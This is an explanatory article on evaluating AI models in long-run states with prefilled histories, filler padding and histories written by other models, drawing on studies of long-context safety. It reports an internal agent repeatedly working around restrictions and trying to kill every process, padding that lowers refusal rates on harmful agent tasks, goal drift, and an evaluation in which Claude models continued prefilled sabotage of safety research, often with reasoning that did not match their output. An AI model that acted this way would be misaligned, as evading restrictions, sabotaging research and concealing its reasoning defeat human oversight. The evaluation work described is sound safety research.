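# Testing AI systems in long-run states with prefilled histories, synthetic memories and simulated users

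## What a long-run state is and when a constructed history can stand in for it

A language model in long use reaches states that a short test never produces. The conversation has grown to hundreds of messages, notes from earlier sessions have piled up, files have changed, and the user may be tired, attached or upset. Reaching such a state through real use takes hours or weeks, so testers often construct it themselves. They write or copy a long history, give it to the model as its own past, and observe what it does next. The quality of the evidence depends on whether the constructed state includes everything that affects the model's next action, and on how often real use leads to that state.

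OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests missed. They appeared during limited, monitored use inside the company of an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models that met a restriction would stop and return to the user. This one often kept trying, in one case for an hour, until it found a way around the restriction. In another case, each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

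OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests from the incidents, trained the model to hold on to instructions, and added a monitor that reviews an entire run instead of single actions. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

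According to a footnote in the account, replayed runs may not repeat the original behaviour, because the model's output is partly random and OpenAI could rebuild the environments only imperfectly. This caveat applies to replays in general. If the behaviour does not recur, the safeguards may have worked, the model may have happened to take another path, or the rebuilt environment may have lacked whatever triggered the behaviour. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or how often the original behaviour recurred.

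### The parts of a long-run state

Language models read and write text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A turn is one round in which the model reads the text so far and produces an output. The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that the model can read when it produces that output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, so the novel would fit. Anthropic also says that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, which is one reason to test models late in a conversation as well as early.

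An agent is a model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop so that it can act as well as answer. Some of the model's outputs are tool calls, which are text in a fixed format that the harness recognises as commands, such as "look up this order" or "run this program", and carries out. The harness assembles the context for each turn, including the results of earlier tool calls. It often also keeps a memory store, which holds records outside the context window that the harness can bring back in later turns or sessions. When the context fills up, many harnesses replace the older history with a shorter summary, which is called compaction.

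Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the state of an agent at round $r$ as five things:

$$S_r = (G,\ C_r,\ M_r,\ \mathrm{Tools}_r,\ E_r)$$

Here $G$ is the user's goal, $C_r$ the conversation history, $M_r$ whatever the harness has fetched from memory or documents, $\mathrm{Tools}_r$ the available tools, and $E_r$ the environment, which covers the clock, files, databases, web pages and the people who respond. In the paper's running example, a support agent handles a refund dispute. $C_r$ is the conversation so far, $M_r$ holds the refund policy and the customer's account history, and $E_r$ includes the order database and the support queue.

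The harness builds a context $c_r$ from this state. The model turns the context into an output $Y_r$, the harness parses the output into an action $A_r$, and the environment returns an observation $O_r$ that depends on the action and the environment's current condition. All of this updates the state to $S_{r+1}$, and the loop repeats.

A long-run state is everything in $S_r$, including the user, that can affect the system's next action after long use. A history includes much less, only the messages and tool results before the turn under test. Most problems with constructed histories come from this difference.

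### Why the origin of the text drops out

Companies that sell access to models already let customers write the past conversation themselves. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" and shows developers how to write out earlier turns, using a knock-knock joke with alternating user and assistant messages as the example. The model continues from this text whether or not it produced the assistant's lines.

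It can do so because of the way it generates text. Given a context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder, the procedure that picks a token, then chooses one according to its settings. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice. The chosen token joins the context and the process repeats. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), $\lambda$ for the decoder settings, $c$ for the context and $o$ for the way the context came about. Then

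$$\Pr(Y = y \mid c,\ o) \;=\; \Pr\nolimits_{\theta,\lambda}(Y = y \mid c)$$

and $o$ drops out. If 300 turns of real use produced a certain string of tokens, and a tester pasted the same string into a request a second ago, the next output has the same probability distribution in both cases. Providers do save some intermediate results between turns to avoid recomputing them, but these are themselves a function of the tokens already read, so they carry nothing extra.

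The claim is about distributions, so two individual outputs may still differ. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model produce the same output if they have the same weights, context, decoder and stream of pseudo-random numbers, and if their arithmetic comes out identically. The first token is then the same in both copies, which keeps their contexts equal, so the second token is the same too, and so on by induction.

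A history is prefilled when testers give it to the tested model as its own past although the model did not produce it in that run. The formula justifies prefilling only when the context is identical to the real one, which an invented history never is. The invented text may resemble a real late conversation in length or topic, but it differs in many small ways, any of which could shift the probabilities by an amount the formula does not bound. A test's fidelity is how closely behaviour in the built state matches behaviour in the state it stands for, and testers can determine it only by measurement.

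### Failure rates and the histories behind them

Suppose every context were exact. A test on a constructed history would still answer only half of the question that matters to someone releasing a model. Let $h$ range over all the histories that can arise in deployment, meaning real use by real users. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that deployment arrives at $h$, and $f(h)$ the probability that the system fails on its next action once it is there. The failure rate in deployment is

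$$R = \sum_h P(h)\, f(h)$$

A tester who builds $h$ and samples the model's continuation many times is estimating $f(h)$. The samples give no information about $P(h)$, because the tester put the model in $h$.

Suppose a model fails 20% of the time in one kind of late state and once in 10,000 in every other state. If one session in a thousand reaches the late state, the overall failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, and the late state accounts for two thirds of all failures. If one session in a million reaches it, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,000, and the late state contributes very little. The test gives a failure rate of 20% in both cases, so someone has to estimate $P(h)$ separately, from logs of real use or with statistical methods made for rare states.

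OpenAI's replays fit this description. The company chose environments in which the model had already misbehaved, which is a sensible way to check a safeguard but doesn't estimate how often staff would run into such situations. Elsewhere in the same account, OpenAI sets a stricter standard for $P(h)$ by saying that the most useful tests match real use in both how long runs last and how often each kind of run occurs.

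$P(h)$ also depends on the model under test, which is easy to forget. A history is a series of exchanges, so its probability is a product. If $x_t$ is what arrives from outside at turn $t$ (a user's message or a tool's result), $y_t$ is the model's output, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything before, then

$$P(h) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t \mid h_{t-1})\;\pi(y_t \mid h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $u$ describes the users and the environment and $\pi$ describes the model. An on-policy history is one that the tested model produced itself, so the factors $\pi$ are its own. An off-policy history comes from another model, a person or a script, and its factors belong to somebody else.

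An off-policy history still gives a valid $f(h)$, because if the tested model reads the text, its response is real. The risk is that $P(h)$ is close to zero for this model. For example, a weaker model might write 300 turns in which it goes along with an increasingly odd request, when the tested model would have objected at turn 40. The test then measures behaviour at turn 301 of a conversation that would have gone differently from turn 40 on.

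Recorded histories can also miss a model's failures, as the July 2026 case suggests. If earlier models stopped at a restriction and the new model kept going for an hour, histories recorded from the earlier models would end at the restriction, and a test suite made of them would contain none of the states in which the new model failed. The same problem returns after every fix. Once OpenAI had trained the model to remember instructions better, runs recorded before that training were off-policy for the retrained model.

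### What the text leaves out

The formula assumes that the tester knows which tokens the model reads, that the weights stay fixed, and that only the next output matters. Each assumption fails in some deployed systems.

Memory stores are common, and a test that copies only the conversation leaves out their contents. Suppose the support agent saved a note in an earlier session that a colleague had promised this customer a refund. A tester copies all 300 turns of the current conversation but leaves the store empty. At the next turn the harness searches the store and finds nothing, while the deployed agent would have had the promise in its context. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying the whole constructed context, including what the harness retrieved, the state of memory and the list of tools.

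When a history depends on files or running processes, the model may read the right text and choose an action, but the action then runs in an environment that doesn't match the history. In one of the low-severity incidents in OpenAI's replays, a number of processes had got stuck and every shell command hung, and the model responded by trying to kill every process it had permission to kill. A tester could write a history in which commands hang, but the tested model's first command would run on a healthy machine and return at once, so the model would no longer face the same problem. To reproduce the incident, the tester needs a machine in the same bad condition, either by recreating that condition or by saving the running environment and branching from the copy.

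#### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the visible answer, and whether those steps stay in the context depends on the model and the harness. Anthropic's API keeps earlier reasoning by default on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and strips it on older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, models released before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, GPT-5.6 models include it, and reasoning does not carry over from one model family to another. A log of visible messages is therefore a fairly accurate record of what an older model would have read at turn 300, but it lacks the earlier reasoning that a newer model would also have read.

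A tester cannot simply supply the missing reasoning on the newest Claude models. Anthropic encrypts it, and according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each reasoning block works only after the exact system prompt, tools and messages that originally preceded it. If a request changes any of these, the interface returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the affected blocks and processes the request. Anthropic also ties blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models to the customer's account. If a tester sends such blocks from an unlinked account, the interface silently discards them and still processes the request.

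The rule is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone extracts a model's reasoning to train another model without permission. Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* explains that users could edit the conversation before a reasoning block and get Claude to print the block's contents. Testers make the same kind of edit for other purposes. If they take a real session, change one message at turn 150 and look at what happens at turn 300, they lose all the reasoning from the turns after the change. If they move a customer's session into a test account, they may lose all of its reasoning. The interface's response lists the dropped blocks, so testers can find out what was lost by checking it.

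A harness can also remove reasoning by mistake. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that affected the company's coding agent from 26 March to 10 April 2026. Engineers had meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because resuming such a session was expensive. The bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Neither Anthropic's own usage nor its evaluations reproduced the reported problems at first, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug changed the model's context, but not the model itself or the conversation the user saw.

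Even an exact log kept by the customer can differ from what the model received. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that alters the prompt on the server before it reaches Claude, while the customer's application keeps the full history. Some models also receive text that the customer never sent. On Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the interface inserts a count of the remaining tokens after each tool call. For a test of a late state, it is therefore worth recording the context that went into the model, where the provider makes it available.

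#### Changes in the model or in the arithmetic

Sometimes the context is right but $\theta$ is wrong. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists silent updates among the causes of varying output. A provider may put a new version or a fine-tuned variant behind the same model name, so that identical requests get different answers. The model can also change within a conversation. Anthropic notes that a router may send a turn to a different model, and that a fallback after a refusal may do the same, in which case the substitute answers without the first model's reasoning. Some histories in real deployment are therefore partly off-policy, and a tester who uses only on-policy histories will miss them.

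Serving hardware introduces a subtler difference. The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and the fast routines on graphics chips choose an order that depends on the shape of the computation. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, so the other requests in a batch can change a request's scores very slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the decoder picks.

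In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical requests at temperature zero gave differing outputs about a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini and under a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b, both older models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could alter responses significantly, especially in reasoning models. Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't avoid the problem, because the rounding shifts the token probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out.

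This is probably a minor worry for estimates of $f(h)$, since a tester who samples hundreds of continuations averages over it. It matters more for a single replay, where one changed token can turn an order lookup into an escalation to a manager, after which the two runs have different histories. A tester who replays an incident once without seeing the problem therefore can't conclude that it is gone, however carefully the transcript was reproduced.

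Weights that change during use are a more fundamental exception. Present-day products mostly keep $\theta$ fixed between releases, and the argument depends on this. Suppose instead that an operator retrained a companion chatbot every night on each user's conversations. After six months, the user's history would be reflected in the weights as well as in the text. A tester who pasted those conversations into a fresh copy would reproduce $c$ but not $\theta$, and would need the user's own copy of the model.

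The text also leaves out the user's condition. Someone who has talked to a chatbot all night may type the same words as someone who sat down five minutes ago. This difference doesn't affect the model's next output, because the model reads only the words. But the exhausted person may take the model's advice or react badly to it, and their condition will shape their next message. The longer a test runs on from the constructed point, the more its result depends on the person or program playing the user.

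### What a ready-made history saves

A model reads its whole context again at every turn, and that is what makes long sessions expensive. Take a session of 300 turns, each of which adds 1,000 tokens. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first turn, 2,000 at the second and 300,000 at the last:

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 300) = 1{,}000 \times \frac{300 \times 301}{2} \approx 45 \text{ million}$$

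If a tester already has the history and wants only the last turn, the model reads 0.3 million tokens once, about 150 times fewer than it would read running the whole session turn by turn. The ratio rises with session length because the total read across all turns grows with the square of the number of turns.

Prompt caching narrows the gap. The provider saves the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, and when a later request starts with exactly the same tokens, it reuses them and charges less. In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, a million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8.00 at the ordinary rate, $10.00 when the provider writes them to the cache for 30 minutes, and $0.40 when it reads them back. Applied to the example, and counting input charges only, these prices give:

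| | One test | One hundred tests |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 300 turns, no caching | $361 | $36,120 |
| Run all 300 turns, with caching | $21 | $2,094 |
| Read a ready-made history, no caching | $2.40 | $240 |
| Read a ready-made history, with caching | $3.00 | $15 |

For one test, caching cuts the cost advantage of the ready-made history from 150-fold to between seven- and ninefold. For a hundred tests, the advantage rises again to about 140-fold, because the provider stores the history once and charges its lowest rate each time another sample reuses it. However, a hundred full sessions yield a hundred different histories, and so some information about where sessions tend to go, whereas a hundred continuations of one history yield a decent estimate of $f(h)$ for a single $h$.

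Other prices shift the figures somewhat. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists doubled input and cache rates for that older model when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The doubled rates would apply to the last 28 turns of the session and to the single reading of the finished history.

Measured agent runs look much like the example. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with a harness that kept the full history. In total, the model read 20 million new input tokens and 420 million cached ones. At list prices, re-reading cached tokens accounted for half of the $420 bill. Long histories also raise costs for testers who run open-weight models on their own hardware, because each token takes longer to generate when the context is long. For three such models, output tokens cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens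 as with one of 16,000. A constructed history incurs that cost only on the turns under test.

Caching is fragile, however. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the entire beginning of the prompt has to match, so editing an early message or compacting the history stops reuse from that point on. Saved results also expire. The default minimum lifetime is 30 minutes, and a 12-hour minimum costs twice as much to write. A user who sends ten messages over a day will often come back to an expired cache, and if that happened at every turn, caching would save nothing.

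Elapsed time may matter more than tokens. At ten messages a day, that user takes a month to reach 300 turns. Even an agent that needs no human and finishes a turn every minute takes five hours. A larger budget lets a tester run more sessions in parallel but barely shortens each one, because each turn must wait for the previous one to end. A company with two weeks between finishing a model and releasing it cannot run a month-long session, so a prefilled history is its only way to see how the model behaves at turn 300 of such a session.

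A test that skips the waiting can miss faults that depend on elapsed time. The fault in Anthropic's coding agent appeared only after a session had sat idle for more than an hour. A test that ran 300 turns back to back would have missed it. Pasting a history straight into the model would have missed it too, because the timer that triggered the fault was in the harness.

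## Padding a short test with filler text

The easiest way to construct a late state is to take an existing short test and insert text until the context reaches the wanted length. The tester doesn't need a plausible history or a long run, and can score the same task in the same way at a thousand tokens and at several hundred thousand. Any systematic change in behaviour must then come from the inserted text, but a single padded test can't show whether the cause is the text's amount, position or content.

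### Four kinds of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent harmful multi-step jobs, such as fraud or disinformation, along with benign ones and simulated tools for doing them. They used four kinds of text:

- random tokens from a tokenizer's vocabulary, which read as gibberish
- unrelated fiction, cut from long compilations of humour, mythology, science fiction, crime and romance
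- related text, mostly Wikipedia articles on the task's category, such as a passage on propaganda for a disinformation task
- other task descriptions, harmful and benign, with an instruction to complete only the one real task

The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens. To make sure that any failure came from the padding, the researchers kept only the easiest version of each task, in which the prompt names the first tool to call and spells out the steps. All the models could solve these versions without padding. The researchers used a rubric to score how much of each task the agent completed, and a separate language model, which did not see the padding, labelled refusals.

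The researchers also varied where they placed the padding. Padding before the task sits between the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) and the request, as earlier conversation would when a user asks for something new late in a session. Padding after the task leaves the request further back in the context, which is closer to the situation of an agent that received its job early and has been collecting tool results since.

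With random tokens after the task, refusal rates on harmful requests moved in opposite directions for different models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of these requests without padding and about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew, but the size of the drop is unclear because the paper gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens in its abstract and reports in its results section that the rate halved. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the model neared the limit of its context window, then jumped.

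Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate is weak evidence that its safety training wore off, because the model also stopped being able to do benign tasks. Its score on them fell steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, so fewer refusals did not mean that more harm got done. GPT-4.1-nano's benign score fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered its extra refusals. A refusal rate from a padded test is therefore hard to interpret without the benign score. The share of delayed refusals, in which the agent makes some tool calls before it declines, also grew with length, especially in Grok 4 Fast. This may be the more worrying change for an agent with real tools, because the early calls could already do damage.

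The kind of padding also affected GPT-4.1-nano, whose scores on harmful tasks were highest with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other task descriptions. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order. Both models degraded more slowly when the padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues guess that models handle a large gap between an instruction and its execution badly because such gaps are rare in training.

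"The model at 200,000 tokens" therefore covers at least eight different conditions here, and they produce different results. All four models date from 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to current ones, but the warning about test design remains more useful.

### Length against the pattern of past behaviour

Unlike random tokens, a long history also shows the model how it has been behaving. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate this effect from that of length. Its agent manages a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. Each time step is a trading quarter in which the agent receives news, a budget and a list of stocks, and buys or sells with simulated tools. Stocks with higher growth also have higher emissions, so the agent cannot pursue profit and low emissions at once.

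In the main experiment, the system prompt gave the agent the goal of minimising emissions, but told it to maximise profit first, until the firm managed $5 billion. The agent had to notice when the firm passed that mark and then switch to minimising emissions. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the 64-quarter phase averaged about 91,000 tokens. The researchers then scored the agent over ten more quarters. In the harder version, emails and news articles in those ten quarters also pressed it to keep pursuing profit, without ordering it to.

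*Goal drift* is movement away from the assigned goal, and Arike and colleagues measured it against a baseline run in which the agent had the emissions goal from the start and no pressure. Let $\phi$ be the fraction of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its assigned goal. Then

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. A second score covers what the agent fails to do. Let $\psi$ be the fraction of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks. Then

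$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_{\text{test}} - \psi_{\text{baseline}})$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase in all four, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted, and never through its purchases.

Two things could explain the growth. A longer profit phase puts more distance between the system prompt and the current decision, and it fills the context with more examples of the agent buying high-emission stocks. Arike and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a set-up to see what it contributed.

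To test whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift, they replaced the profit phase with a single user message that repeated one token until it matched the deleted text in length. The ten scored quarters then ran as before, with the pressure to chase profit. The system prompt was as far away as in the original, but the context held no record of profit-seeking. If distance caused the drift, the scores should have stayed about the same. They were much lower and rose only slightly as the filler got longer, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score.

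To test the other explanation, they kept the user messages from the profit phase and replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random strings. An agent that continued this pattern of answering every quarter with nonsense would call no tools, invest nothing and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense turns, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here.

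The results suggest that a model's record of its own behaviour matters more than the length of the text before it. The evidence is thin, though, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive. They compared each model's drift in the ablation with its drift in the original experiment across five phase lengths. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. In the nonsense-turn ablation, only GPT-4o's correlation on inaction passed this threshold, at 0.89, and its correlation on actions was 0.16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlations were undefined. Two quantities that both rise with length will also correlate to some extent whatever the cause.

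Another problem with the nonsense turns is that an agent that breaks down and stops calling tools gets the same high score as one that calmly buys oil stocks, even though only the second looks like drift in the ordinary sense.

The repeated-token result is also narrower than it looks. One token repeated 39,000 times is about the easiest text to ignore, and the ablations stopped at 32 quarters, which averaged roughly 39,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues saw the worst damage above 50,000 tokens, with text that was harder to ignore. The two sets of results barely overlap in length, so they don't conflict.

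Arike and colleagues also ran an ablation that emptied the context at the end of the profit phase but left the portfolio in place. The agent's purchases then showed hardly any drift in the late condition of its environment, and inheriting more stocks did not increase the drift. In this simulation, at least, drift depended on the conversation rather than on the accumulated state outside it.

Newer models resist the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B under 30 quarters of pressure, with the assigned goal unchanged throughout. GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models showed only minor fluctuations. Some of them did drift when they continued a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, an effect of who wrote the history rather than its length. The paper did not repeat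 the two filler ablations, so the evidence in this environment that pattern matters more than distance still comes from 2024 models.

### Long contexts that hang together

Instead of adding filler, testers can generate a long context by running a simulated environment, so that every part belongs to one sequence of events. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a guessing game. The environment picks a hidden item, in one version a Pokémon, and a player searches for candidates, guesses, and learns which attributes of the guess match. A rule-based program plays hundreds of rounds, producing a log of searches, results, guesses and feedback that is 32,000 to 4 million tokens long. The tested model then answers questions about the log or names the hidden item. Some versions replace the names with abstract codes so that the model can't use prior knowledge of Pokémon.

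Fang and colleagues also varied the shape of the log while keeping its total length comparable. One format had many rounds with short search results, the other had few rounds with very long ones. For each question they computed an "adequate context length", the number of tokens a model has to go through to find and assemble the evidence. This depends only on the log, and not on any model's answers. For GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with logs of 128,000 tokens, the results were:

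| Log format | Question about | Adequate context length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few long rounds | Feedback on guesses | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
| Many short rounds | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Many short rounds | Search results | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Few long rounds | Search results | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

Accuracy varies by more than 40 points at the same total length, and it falls as the evidence spreads out. Four cells are too few to establish a general rule, but a single figure for "accuracy at 128,000 tokens" would mostly reflect the test's format. Padded tests tend to be at the easy end of this range, because the model needs nothing from the filler. Padding may be harder than real text in other ways, though. Grok 4.1 still scored above 50% on logs of 2 million tokens, while the related Grok 4 Fast's performance had collapsed with 100,000 random tokens.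 The tasks and models differ, so this is only weak evidence.

These logs are coherent but off-policy, since a program made the moves. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can keep track of a long sequence of events, not whether it would carry on a habit it had formed during them.

### Filler and real history on newer models

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) has the most direct comparison of filler and real history on recent models. It tested reasoning models on the same problem alone, after a long stretch of Shakespeare, and after an earlier turn in which the user had asked the model to solve an unrelated problem. Both kinds of context usually shortened the models' reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Shakespeare shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by about two thirds and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 58%. An earlier problem shortened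 its reasoning slightly less, and its accuracy was 73%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning shortened by 16% after Shakespeare and by 74% after an earlier problem, with almost no change in accuracy in either condition. Filler would have been a poor substitute for even one real turn of history, overstating its effect on gpt-oss-120b and understating its effect on the length of Gemini's reasoning.

Rodionov and colleagues also isolated the effect of length. They took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite that stretch with varying amounts of Shakespeare at the start of the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within that stretch 21% of the time with no filler and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the filler, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less often. Since only the filler changed, irrelevant text alone can make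 a model check its work less.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed content from real histories instead of adding filler. In each conversation, a user revealed a task piece by piece, and a model replied at every turn. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers then replayed the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was small, and the shorter context might have explained it. So on a subset of 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original. Scores on this subset rose by 0.068 with the padded replies and by 0.069 with the short ones. The gain therefore came from removing the models' own words, not from shortening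 the context.

They then took 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. The 64% probably overstates how well the method works, because the conversations were chosen for having gone badly and each got about six attempts at improvement.

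Whether agents keep following rules over a long session is closer to a safety question. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session and later checked whether they still followed them. Some runs added definitions of 20 realistic cloud tools to the context, about 10,000 tokens. Others added 20 similarly structured dummy definitions with neutral content, or nothing. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the realistic definitions raised the share of runs with a broken rule by 12.7 percentage points, and the neutral ones accounted for 38% of that increase. In Llama 3.3 70B, the neutral definitions accounted for none of the increase, even though they were longer on average than the realistic ones. Gamage ran the neutral condition only on these two older models, and the rules concerned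 things like bullet points, so it is an open question whether a rule against revealing passwords would behave the same way.

### Padding as a control

Gamage's comparison suggests the best use for padding, which is as one arm of an experiment that also has a real history in it. Let $f(s)$ be the failure rate on the short test, $f(p)$ the rate after padding, and $f(h)$ the rate after a real history of the same length. Then

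$$f(h) - f(s) = \underbrace{[f(p) - f(s)]}_{\text{length and position}} + \underbrace{[f(h) - f(p)]}_{\text{everything else in the history}}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the realistic tools in place of $h$, the 12.7 points split into about 4.8 and 7.9. The split depends on the filler, so it helps to test more than one kind. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses three kinds of filler for maths problems: other problems with worked solutions, the same problems without solutions, and unrelated prose. If the results differ between fillers, the first bracket also includes some effect of the filler's content.

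Padding a test with filler text leaves out the commitments an agent makes during a real long run. A support agent may have told a customer at turn 40 that a refund was on its way, and at turn 300 it has to honour that promise or break it. Filler also leaves out the habits a model may pick up from its own earlier output. In Gamage's runs without added tools, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25. Each list it wrote stayed in its context as an example to copy, but Gamage could not separate the effect of those examples from that of the growing context.

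Early mistakes also compound over a long task, but filler lengthens the context without adding steps that depend on earlier ones. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that agents tended to make their first error about a third of the way through a long task and rarely recovered. The models were mostly from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Success fell with the number of dependent steps at nearly the same rate whether the steps arrived one per turn or all in a single prompt. Mittal calls the single-prompt condition "padded", but it contains no filler.

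Some of these effects appear without a very long history. In *AMEL* (2026), which measured how earlier messages bias a model's judgments, five turns of biased history shifted the judgments about as much as fifty. Arike and colleagues, by contrast, found that drift grew with each added stretch of past behaviour, and the difference may lie in the task. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a related difference between two forms of sycophancy. Models tended to agree with users more when the context contained any material from the user, but they mirrored a user's worldview only when the context revealed it. A tester who fills the window with Shakespeare therefore can't observe the mirroring, however long the test runs.

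## Histories written by another model or by the tester

Testers can't use filler text to see how a model behaves after something has gone wrong, so they write a mistake into the history and present it as the model's own.

Testers start with a run that contains the behaviour they want to study, written by a person or generated by another model. They cut the run at a chosen point, for example after the agent has decided to falsify a result but before it has reported to anyone. They put everything before the cut into a request that labels the agent's messages as the tested model's own, with tool calls and results in the format that the tested model's harness uses. The tested model then produces the next steps. A grader, usually another language model backed by human checks, judges whether it continued the behaviour, stopped, or told the user what had happened.

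The inserted text can be a complete turn or an unfinished one. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used both kinds on questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. In one version, they supplied a complete earlier answer favouring the option the model normally rejects, then asked for a final choice. In two others, they supplied either half a line of reasoning or about the first 25 words of an answer, which the model had to continue mid-sentence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the unfinished turn as the more powerful technique. Anthropic does not generally offer it to outside users on Claude Opus 4.6 or newer models, so most outside testers of those models have to use complete turns.

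### Continuing another model's sabotage

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, April 2026) applies the method to four Claude models in the role of research agents inside an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran 297 scenarios that differed in the motive for the research, the research method, and whether the research threatened the continued operation of the model under test. The models ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on top of an open-source auditing tool called Petri.

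Kirk and colleagues' evaluation has two parts. In the unprompted part, the tested model carried out a whole task by itself and had the opportunity to sabotage it. In the continuation part, a separate model generated runs in which an agent reasoned about sabotaging the research and began to do it. The researchers refined these runs over several rounds to make them realistic, cut them off at various points, and gave them to the tested model as its own task history. Language models graded the outcomes, and people reviewed the grading.

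| Model | Sabotage in the unprompted part | Actively continued sabotage | Reasoning and output at odds, among continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 0% | – |

The graders flagged a few unprompted runs, but human reviewers traced all of these to grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help with safety research, while earlier models often refused.

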